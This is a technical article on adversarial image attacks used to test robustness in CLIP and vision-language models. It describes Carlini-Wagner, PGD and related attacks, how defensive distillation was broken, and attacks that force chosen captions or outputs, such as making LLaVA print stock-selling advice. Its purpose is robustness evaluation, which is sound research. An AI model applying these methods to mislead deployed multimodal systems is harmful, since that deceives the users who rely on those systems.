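# Unconstrained Carlini-Wagner attacks and smoothing-based attacks as robustness tests for multimodal models

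## What is being tested when a vision-language model is called robust?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has altered its inputs to make it fail. A vision-language model takes in both images and text, and attackers mostly target the images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies, 58 of which involve image or video inputs. An adversarial image is one altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, and the perturbation is the difference between that image and the original.

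Most claims that vision-language models are robust rest on norm-bounded attacks, which look for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit. The unconstrained Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest perturbation that works, and smoothing-based attacks make perturbations that still work after blurring, noise and other image processing. To see what these attacks add, we need to know what the norm-bounded test measures, and for vision-language models that test developed around CLIP.

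### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), consists of two neural networks. The image encoder φ turns an image x into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder ψ turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, pulling each image's embedding toward that of its own caption and away from those of other captions.

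To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes each candidate class into a short prompt tₖ, such as "a photo of a cat", and compares the image with every prompt. The comparison is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

sₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)) = φ(x) · ψ(tₖ) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖ψ(tₖ)‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. CLIP picks the class with the highest similarity. To get a probability for each class, it multiplies the similarities by a constant and applies a softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to one. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the particular classes. Someone who wants to tell beagles from basset hounds only has to write a prompt for each breed.

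An attacker who can change only the image can affect CLIP's output only through the image embedding φ(x). The prompt embeddings stay fixed, so the attacker must change the image until φ(x) lies closer to a wrong prompt's embedding than to the right one's. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that CLIP with fixed prompts is an image classifier like any other, so standard attacks on image classifiers apply to it.

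LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open models that describe pictures and answer questions about them, each connect the same CLIP image encoder to a language model without changing the encoder's weights. An error in the encoder therefore passes straight to the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5 by changing each color value in an image by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Its caption score on the COCO dataset, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell from 115.5 to 3.1. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about pictures, fell from 74.5% to zero. CLIP's own accuracy as a classifier, averaged over 13 datasets, also fell from 73.1% to zero.

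Each task had its own perturbation, so the figures alone do not show that a single image can disrupt all of them. Better evidence comes from images made to attack OpenFlamingo and then given to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score on them was 25.5, although the two systems have different language models and share only the encoder. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that images altered using public CLIP models can also mislead commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

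### How large is a small change?

CLIP commonly takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Models rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which is why the literature uses fractions such as 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can hold.

Two measures of a perturbation δ are common. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ as a vector, √(Σ δᵢ²). A norm-bounded attack allows only perturbations with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, for a fixed limit ε. Under an L∞ limit of 1/255, a red value of 120 may become 119 or 121, and under 4/255 it may become anything from 116 to 124. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible, while a user who looks closely could notice 4/255.

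The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make to an image. Changing each of the image's 150,528 color values by 1/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.5. An attacker restricted only by an L2 limit of 1.5 could instead switch two values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest alone. An L∞ limit of 1/255 prevents this by capping the change to each value. Nearly all the standard robustness figures for CLIP use an L∞ limit.

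### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The usual way to search inside the limit is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack for image classifiers. On CLIP, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original image, usually with a little random noise inside the limit.
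2. Run the model and compute a loss that grows as the model gets the image more wrong. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that CLIP gives to the true class.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for every color value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
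5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
6. Repeat from the second step, ten times in much of the work on CLIP.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and y for the true class:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₙ, y)) )

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. For undefended CLIP, it is close to zero. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), ten steps of PGD at 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 87.4% to 1.0% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

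To test how well PGD finds the worst image inside the limit, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The losses it reached were close together, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their experiments used plain image classifiers, and they cautioned that one can never be certain of having found the most adversarial example.

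Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of this loss is a sum of terms, each multiplied by either one minus the probability of the true class or the probability of a wrong class. When the model is almost certain of the right answer, all these factors are nearly zero, the computer rounds them to zero, and PGD has no direction to move in. Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one test, a classifier of small photographs with 81.3% accuracy on clean images kept 79.7% under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, but only 41.2% when the attack used another loss.

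Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between class scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers that were claimed to be robust. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one classifier, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13.

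### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose that a share R of the test images truly have no adversarial image within ε. An attack lowers the measured robust accuracy only when it finds an adversarial image, so the accuracy it yields is an upper bound on R. A successful attack is conclusive because anyone can check the adversarial image. When an attack fails, either the model is robust on that image or the attack is too weak, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases.

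Schlarmann and colleagues used targeted attacks to try to make LLaVA, which had no defense, print an exact sentence they had chosen, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With 10,000 iterations and a perturbation limit of 2/255, they succeeded on every image. With 500 iterations the attack did much worse, so a test that stopped there could have made LLaVA look more robust than it is.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists checks that help tell the two explanations apart. Doubling the number of iterations should make no difference. Raising ε far enough should bring accuracy down to random guessing. An attack without gradients should do worse than one with them. If it does better, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial images. These checks catch errors, but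 passing them is not proof. Accuracy can also depend heavily on the choice of attack, even at the same ε. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), one defense for CLIP keeps 25.4% accuracy at 4/255 under one attack and 0.3% under another.

### The defenses, and what the attacker knows about them

Defenses for CLIP fall into two broad groups, according to whether they change the model's weights. Adversarial fine-tuning changes them by training the image encoder further on adversarial images, which are generated during training to maximize the loss that the training minimizes. TeCoA, the first such method for CLIP, pulls the embedding of each adversarial image toward the prompt for its true class. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces PMG-AFT, which also pulls the model toward the outputs of the original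 CLIP to preserve what was learned in pre-training. FARE, the method of *Robust CLIP*, needs no labels and trains the encoder to give a perturbed image nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one.

Test-time defenses change the input, the prompt or the features at inference and leave the model's weights unchanged. Some tune the prompt for each image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes a counterattack that adds a second perturbation to push the image's embedding away from where the attacker left it. Others, called purification defenses, try to remove the attacker's perturbation before the model receives the image, often using a generative model.

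Researchers are still working on both adversarial fine-tuning and test-time defenses. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares a new fine-tuning method with TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) proposes another test-time defense. Fu and Zhang compare six methods from the two groups and conclude that the training-free methods do better than adversarial fine-tuning. They base this ranking on a single attack, ten-step PGD at 1/255.

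Whether such a ranking is meaningful depends on what the attacker knew about the defense. In a defense-unaware attack, the attacker computes the adversarial image on the undefended model and then feeds it to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense, designs the attack for it, and optimizes the image through it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack comes after the defense is completely specified and is restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker.

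The distinction matters less for adversarial fine-tuning, since the defense is in the weights and an attacker who computes gradients through those weights is already attacking it. Carlini and colleagues still warn against testing with the same attack used in training. TeCoA's original recipe trained on two-step PGD at 1/255, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). For test-time defenses, the distinction can decide the result. *FPT-Noise* (2025) explicitly makes the usual assumption that attackers have CLIP's weights and gradients but do not know what the user does to the image afterwards.

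Carlini and colleagues see no justification for that assumption, though it has some basis, since CLIP is public and a user's own processing may not be. They call resisting an attacker who doesn't know about the defense "an absolute bare-minimum". Security engineers assume that the attacker will learn the method, and anyone can read about a published defense. A defense can also fail after being tested with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that got around thirteen published defenses whose authors had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

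### What a size limit leaves out

Robust accuracy at a single ε measures how many images a model still classifies correctly under attack, but not how much further each image could be perturbed before the model fails. If a model classifies 60% of images correctly at 4/255 under an adaptive, well-tuned attack, that 60% could include both an image the model misclassifies at 5/255 and one it classifies correctly up to 30/255. Carlini and colleagues give two common definitions of robustness, the worst loss within a fixed budget and the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial image. PGD at a fixed ε addresses the first, while an attack that minimizes the size of the perturbation, such as the unconstrained Carlini-Wagner attack, estimates the second.

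It also remains open whether a model fails on perturbations with other spatial patterns. Both norms ignore where in the picture a change falls. Shuffling a perturbation's values among the pixels leaves its L2 and L∞ norms unchanged, though one version may look like a soft shadow and the other like television static. PGD returns whatever pattern the gradients lead to. A smooth perturbation, one that varies slowly between neighboring pixels, may lie inside the limit without PGD finding it, or lie well outside the limit and still look harmless to a person. Carlini and colleagues themselves say that robustness within a norm limit does not imply robustness to more realistic attacks. A defense that removes static-like noise could pass every test at 1/255 and still fail against a smooth perturbation.

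## How does the original Carlini-Wagner attack search for an image?

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents the distance-minimizing attack, which was designed for plain image classifiers. The attack has three versions, each using a different measure of distance, and later researchers mostly used the L2 version as their benchmark. The attacker needs full access to the model, including its weights and gradients.

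### From a condition to a penalty

The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong class t in advance and wants the model to choose it. Write C(x) for the class the model assigns to image x. The problem is then:

minimize ‖δ‖₂ such that C(x + δ) = t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

Gradient methods cannot deal with the condition C(x + δ) = t. The model's choice jumps from one class to another, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a function f that is zero or negative when the model picks class t and positive when it does not, and add it to the distance:

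minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) such that every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how much misclassification counts relative to distance. If c is too small, the sum is lowest when the image barely changes. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial images for neural networks, had already minimized a similar sum, commonly with cross-entropy as the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack differs mainly in its loss and in how it keeps pixel values in the valid range.

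The loss works on the logits, the class scores Zᵢ that a network computes before the softmax turns them into probabilities. In CLIP, the logits are the cosine similarities multiplied by a constant. For a candidate image x′, the loss is:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is positive until the target ties for the highest logit and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum keeps the loss constant once the target leads by at least κ, the confidence parameter. With κ = 0, which Carlini and Wagner used for their main results, the loss stops falling at the tie. A larger κ makes the attack seek a wider lead for the target. Because κ is measured in logits, the same value can be much easier to reach on a model with larger logits.

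For an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives the loss with the true class y in place of the target: max( Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ, −κ ). The attacker can also run the targeted attack once for every wrong class and keep the result closest to the original image, which is slower but often more accurate.

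"Unconstrained" means that no ε limits how far the search can move from the original image. The first term still penalizes distance, and the pixel values must still be valid. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful if the model gives the target label, however large the change, so a success rate of 100% means little unless one also knows the distances.

### The search on a linear classifier

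A linear classifier with two classes might score an image's true class 3 higher than the other class. If the gradient of this lead has an L2 length of 2, moving the image a distance s in the most effective direction reduces the lead to 3 − 2s, which reaches zero at s = 1.5. The distance to a linear boundary is always the lead divided by the length of its gradient. Croce and Hein (2019) later used this formula to build their own attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

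The Carlini-Wagner attack on this image minimizes

s² + c · max(3 − 2s, −κ)

While the loss is still falling, the slope of this expression is 2s − 2c, which is zero at s = c, so the attack moves the image to s = c. With κ = 0 and c = 1, it stops at s = 1 and fails, because the true class still leads by 1. The smallest c that works is 1.5, which brings the image to the boundary. A larger c gives the same result, because past the boundary the loss is flat and further movement only adds distance. With κ = 1, the loss keeps falling until the wrong class leads by 1, so a c of at least 2 moves the image to s = 2.

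A bounded L2 attack with ε = 1 can move the same image only to s = 1, where the true class still leads, so the attack fails and the model counts as robust on this image. The result would be the same if the boundary were at a distance of 15 instead of 1.5. The Carlini-Wagner attack would return the distance itself, 1.5 or 15, provided that valid pixel values allow a change that large.

Because real networks are not linear, gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. The distance the attack returns is therefore an upper bound on the true minimum distance. To tighten the bound, Carlini and Wagner suggest restarting from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial image found so far.

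### Seven losses and three ways to keep pixels valid

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f, and the margin loss performed best. Five of the candidates, including cross-entropy, use the softmax probabilities Fᵢ, and the other two use the logits directly.

The test images were handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The table gives the average L2 distance for randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of max(z, 0).

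| Loss | tanh variables | Clipping inside the loss | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap in probability, cut off at zero | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Gap in probability, softplus | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
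| Gap in logits, cut off at zero | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Gap in logits, softplus | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 in the second row doesn't show that this attack was better. It failed on more than half of the images, presumably the harder ones. The attack using cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger than those of the attack using the logit gap.

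Carlini and Wagner explain the differences by examining the straight line from an original image to an adversarial one. The target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the original and steep near the boundary. They measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ at the original and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial image, which is about half a million times steeper. For the image to move at all, c must be larger than one divided by the slope at the original, or roughly a million. Once the image has moved, the same c makes the loss overwhelm the distance term, and the search moves toward the target class regardless of distance. The logit gap has a similar slope along the whole line, so a single c can work for the whole search.

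They apply this argument to cross-entropy too, where it fits less well. The logarithm in cross-entropy undoes most of the flattening when the attack aims at a target. With only two classes, cross-entropy equals the softplus of the logit gap, a loss that did well in the comparison. Rounding may explain part of the difference, since a program that computes the probability before taking its logarithm can lose the gradient when the probability rounds to zero. The fifth loss is also hard to interpret because its printed formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. Rony and colleagues describe a clearer problem for untargeted attacks, where cross-entropy often starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, which makes it hard to choose a step size.

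The columns of the table are three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The simplest is to take a gradient step and then clip any value that has left the range. Carlini and Wagner call this projected gradient descent, but unlike the PGD attack it has no ε. It can work poorly with optimizers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because their updates don't account for the change that clipping makes to the image. Clipping inside the loss avoids this problem, but if a value has drifted well above 1, small changes to it don't affect the clipped image, so the gradient doesn't move it back into range.

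The last method replaces the pixel values with new variables w:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1 and the optimizer can change w freely. A mid-gray pixel of 0.5 corresponds to w = 0. Setting w to 1 gives 0.88, and setting it to 3 gives 0.998. The final attack uses this method, although the table shows that simple clipping after each step did just as well for the logit gap. The choice of loss affected the results far more than the method of keeping pixels in range.

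### The full search

With these parts in place, the L2 attack runs as follows. The numbers are those of the loss comparison.

1. Convert the image to the variables w and choose a value for c.
2. Run up to 10,000 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size to each variable, on the squared distance plus c times the loss.
3. If the model now picks the target, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
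4. Repeat for 20 rounds of binary search, narrowing the range of c each time, and keep the closest adversarial image.
5. Round every color value to a whole number from 0 to 255.

This adds up to as many as 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Most of these steps are a precaution, because 92% of the time Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps.

The attack searches over c because the choice of c matters more for real networks than in the linear example. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew. When c is large, the first steps go wherever the loss falls fastest, which may lead away from the nearest adversarial image if the boundary is curved. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works usually gives a good result. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance for the best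 c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Rounding matters because the perturbations are small. On Inception v3, a classifier of photographs from the ImageNet dataset, the untargeted attack needed an average L2 distance of 0.32. Spread evenly over the image's 268,203 color values, that would be about a sixth of the smallest change an image file can store, and rounding would erase it. In practice, rounding made the attack only slightly worse. Where rounding undid the misclassification, the attack could restore it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. All reported success rates are for rounded images.

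DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps toward the nearest boundary, changed images by an average distance of 0.91 on the same network. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the distances were 0.17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.85 for DeepFool.

### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test a particular defense. Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation, which seemed to reduce the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

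Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ / T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, commonly T = 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network of the same size then learns to reproduce those probabilities, again at T = 100. The defender sets the temperature back to 1 when using the second network. Learning from probabilities, which carry more information than labels alone, was meant to smooth out the regions where the network misclassifies adversarial images.

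The procedure inflated the logits. During training, the network has to produce confident answers even though the softmax divides its logits by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger. At T = 1, the softmax no longer divides them. On MNIST, the average sum of the logits' absolute values was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. Logits that large saturate the softmax, so its gradients round to zero, as they can for PGD with cross-entropy when a model is almost certain of its answer.

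Suppose we multiply the logits in the linear example by 100, so that the true class leads by 300 and the gradient has a length of 200. The nearest failure is still at a distance of 300/200 = 1.5, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. But the probability of the wrong class is now about 10⁻¹³⁰, which rounds to zero in an attack through the softmax because the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The Carlini-Wagner attack's margin loss doesn't use the softmax, so the only difference is that the smallest c that works falls from 1.5 to 0.015.

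All three versions of the new attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no value as a defense. The distance on CIFAR-10 nearly doubled, but 0.60 is still tiny, equal to changing each color value by less than 3 out of 255. Raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 had made older attacks fail, but on MNIST it had no effect on the distance the new attack needed (correlation −0.05).

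*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) supports the diagnosis with a simpler repair of an older attack. Papernot and colleagues had used this attack, which changes a few pixels completely. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T before the softmax and made two other small changes. Against a distilled network, the modified attack reached the chosen target on 96.4% of MNIST images while altering 4.7% of the pixels. It succeeded on 86% of images against an undefended network. Saturation does not explain everything, because dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, work. Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

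The same problem appeared in later work. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defense from 2020 that kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Dividing the network's logits by a million lowered that accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%.

### High-confidence images and transfer

Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial images made for one model often fool another, which is called transfer. An attacker can therefore get around a defense that hides a model's gradients by making the images on an undefended model and showing them to the defended one.

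A larger κ can help an image fool a second model as well as the one it was made for. An image made with κ = 0 lies right at the first model's boundary, and another model's boundary will be in a slightly different place. If a second model in the linear example failed only once s reached 1.7, the image made with κ = 0, at s = 1.5, would not fool it, but the image made with κ = 1, at s = 2, would.

To measure how κ affects transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of images that transferred rose steadily and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation made transfer harder but did not prevent it. They recommend that anyone proposing a defense test it with both a strong direct attack and a transfer attack using high-confidence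 images.

### Faster attacks that minimize distance

The attack's main weakness is the time it spends searching for c. Rony and colleagues found that the best value on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, depending on the image, and that adversarially trained models often needed higher values. Their attack, DDN ("decoupled direction and norm"), doesn't use c. In each step, it holds the perturbation's length fixed and adjusts its direction to increase the cross-entropy loss. It then shortens the perturbation by 5% if the model's answer is wrong, or lengthens it by 5% if the answer is right.

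On the linear example, DDN starts from a length of 1 and crosses the boundary after nine increases, at a length of 1.551. It then alternates between the two sides. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the adversarial images move slowly toward the boundary. After 35 steps, the closest is at 1.502.

Rony and colleagues compared DDN with a Carlini-Wagner attack that had nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps, using 1,000 images from each dataset. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack found slightly smaller perturbations, averaging 1.396 against 1.424 for DDN with 1,000 steps, but it took 857 seconds instead of 15. On ImageNet, its perturbations averaged 0.469 and it took more than 35 hours. DDN averaged 0.383 in ten minutes with 100 steps, though it failed on 0.4% of the images. Limiting the Carlini-Wagner attack to 100 steps raised its average distance on ImageNet to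 at least 0.986.

Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, is the distance-minimizing member of AutoAttack. At each step, it approximates the boundary as flat, computes the nearest point on it, and steers back toward the original image. FAB uses the ratio of the logit gap to the gap's gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it. It reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the defense that had kept 90.2% under PGD. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, with five L2 limits each, robust accuracy averaged 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts, which was also three to six times faster. In the worst case, robust accuracy was 65.4 percentage points higher under the Carlini-Wagner attack than under the best attack, so testing with Carlini-Wagner alone would have made the defense look much stronger than it was.

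*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, an attack that extends DDN's idea to other norms and uses the difference of logits as its loss. Each attack in the comparison had about 1,000 model evaluations per run. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the median L2 distances were close together: 0.67 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.66 for FAB, 0.64 for DDN and 0.61 for FMN. On an MNIST model trained against L∞ attacks, the median was 4.22 for Carlini-Wagner and 1.23 for FMN, so Carlini-Wagner overstated the distance more than threefold.

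*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is a broader comparison of 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each limited to 2,000 passes through the model. It ranks DDN first for L2 perturbations on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Carlini-Wagner is not among the top five. However, Rony helped design DDN, and the limit on passes puts Carlini-Wagner at a disadvantage because most versions of it run for 10,000 steps by default. On CIFAR-10, an improved version of PGD, which keeps the perturbation within a fixed bound ε, tied with DDN when the researchers ran it repeatedly to find the smallest ε at which it succeeded. A bounded attack can therefore also measure distance if it is repeated with different bounds.

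The implementation made as much difference as the choice of attack. Cinà and colleagues score each implementation from 0 to 100, where 100 means that for every image it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, five software libraries' versions of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack scored 95.2, 88.6, 81.3, 77.0 and 44.8. The lowest-scoring version stopped after an average of 230 steps.

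## Which version of the attack has been run on multimodal models?

Researchers who test multimodal models often cite Carlini and Wagner's original paper for "the CW attack", but they use the name for two different tests. The unconstrained CW attack returns a distance for each image. The bounded CW attack is PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss in place of cross-entropy, so it has a limit ε and yields a robust accuracy. A paper that reports an ε and the percentage of images still classified correctly almost certainly used the bounded form, while one that reports a success rate and an average distance probably used the unconstrained form.

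### Forcing a caption

In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) ran the unconstrained form of the attack on Show-and-Tell, an image-captioning model that predates CLIP. Show-and-Tell uses a convolutional network, Inception v3, to extract features from the picture and a recurrent network to write the caption one word at a time. Their attack, Show-and-Fool, alters the picture so that the model writes a caption chosen by the attacker.

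At each position t in the caption, the model gives every word k in its vocabulary a logit zₜ(k) and normally picks the highest. If Sₜ is the word the attacker wants there, the attack solves:

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · Σₜ max( maxₖ≠Sₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ), −κ )

This is the original objective with the margin loss summed over word positions, treating each position as a classifier over the vocabulary. A position stops contributing to the gradient once its target word's logit exceeds every other word's by κ, so the optimizer can work on the remaining positions. The logits at each position depend on the words before it, so the attack feeds the model the earlier words of the target caption.

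The attacker can also specify only certain keywords and leave the rest of the sentence to the model. For each keyword, the loss uses the smallest margin over all positions, so the word can appear wherever it is easiest to place. To keep two keywords out of the same position, the attack assigns a large fixed loss to any position that another keyword already occupies. Since there is no target sentence to feed the model, the attack uses the model's current caption and updates it every five steps.

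Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from the COCO dataset, using 1,000 steps of Adam for each value of c and five rounds of search over c. Their targets were captions the model had written for other pictures, so that the model could produce every target. They counted an attack on a full caption as a success only if the model wrote the target word for word. They stored pixel values from −1 to 1, so the table halves their distances to match a 0-to-1 scale.

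| Attack | Success rate | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 1.11 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 0.79 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 1.18 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 1.31 |
| Unconstrained CW on the image classifier only | 22.4% | 1.44 |
| Iterated fast gradient sign on the image classifier only | 34.5% | 7.80 |

A distance of 1.11 is small, equal to a change of about half of 1/255 per color value if spread evenly over the image. It is still more than three times the 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed to make Inception v3 give any wrong class. A larger distance might be expected, because a single perturbation has to determine every word of a sentence. In one example, a perturbation with a distance of 0.64 caused a picture of a cake to be captioned "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

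The last two rows of the table come from a different experiment. Chen and colleagues attacked Inception v3 as an ordinary classifier on 800 ImageNet photographs, succeeded on all of them, and then gave the altered images to the captioner. They counted a success if the caption contained any word from the target label or from up to five levels of broader categories, such as "food" for broccoli. Most of the images failed even by that loose standard. The images Schlarmann and colleagues made on OpenFlamingo did transfer to LLaVA, but those two systems share an encoder, whereas an attack on Inception's class scores does not necessarily change the features that a captioner uses.

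When the target was a full caption, the attack failed on 4.2% of the images, even with no limit on how much it could change them. On these images, raising c from 1 to 10 brought the captions closer to the target, increasing BLEU-1, a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, from 0.57 to 0.73. Raising c further, to 10,000, increased the average distance from the original image from 1.7 to 11.7 without improving the score. Either the search missed a change that would have produced the target caption, or no such change existed.

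Chen and colleagues also tested whether raising the confidence parameter κ, which had mattered so much for transfer between digit classifiers, helps the images fool a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. With c fixed at 1,000, raising κ from 1 to 10 increased the average distance from 2.2 to 10.9, but the second model's BLEU-1 score against the target rose only from 0.48 to 0.53. The two models' captions for the same unaltered picture scored 0.65 against each other, so there was not much room to improve. Raising c from 10 to 1,000 with κ fixed at 1 improved the score more, from 0.40 to 0.48, and increased the distance only from 1.6 to 2.2.

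### MirrorCheck's classifiers

In *MirrorCheck*, Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024) tested a defense for vision-language models against CW and other attacks, but they ran CW only on two image classifiers, DenseNet and MobileNet. MirrorCheck detects attacks by giving the model's caption to a text-to-image generator and comparing the generated picture with the input, using image encoders such as CLIP's. It flags the input if the two are too dissimilar. For a classifier, it uses the class name instead of a caption. A stronger version picks the generator and the encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights each time.

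The study tested its seven vision-language models with other attacks. Fares and colleagues say all attack settings follow the original implementations, so their CW attack is presumably unconstrained, although they define the attacker as norm-bounded. Half the images were clean and half were altered, so guessing would score 50%. MirrorCheck's accuracy against CW was 78% to 83% on DenseNet and 72% to 75% on MobileNet, the lowest for any attack on either classifier.

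In the classifier results, going from one randomly chosen encoder to three lowers the detection rate by exactly half a percentage point in all 33 combinations of classifier, attack and noise level. Separate measurements of a randomized detector would be unlikely to agree so closely, and the rates for vision-language models show no such pattern. The CW figures therefore deserve little weight, even as evidence about classifiers.

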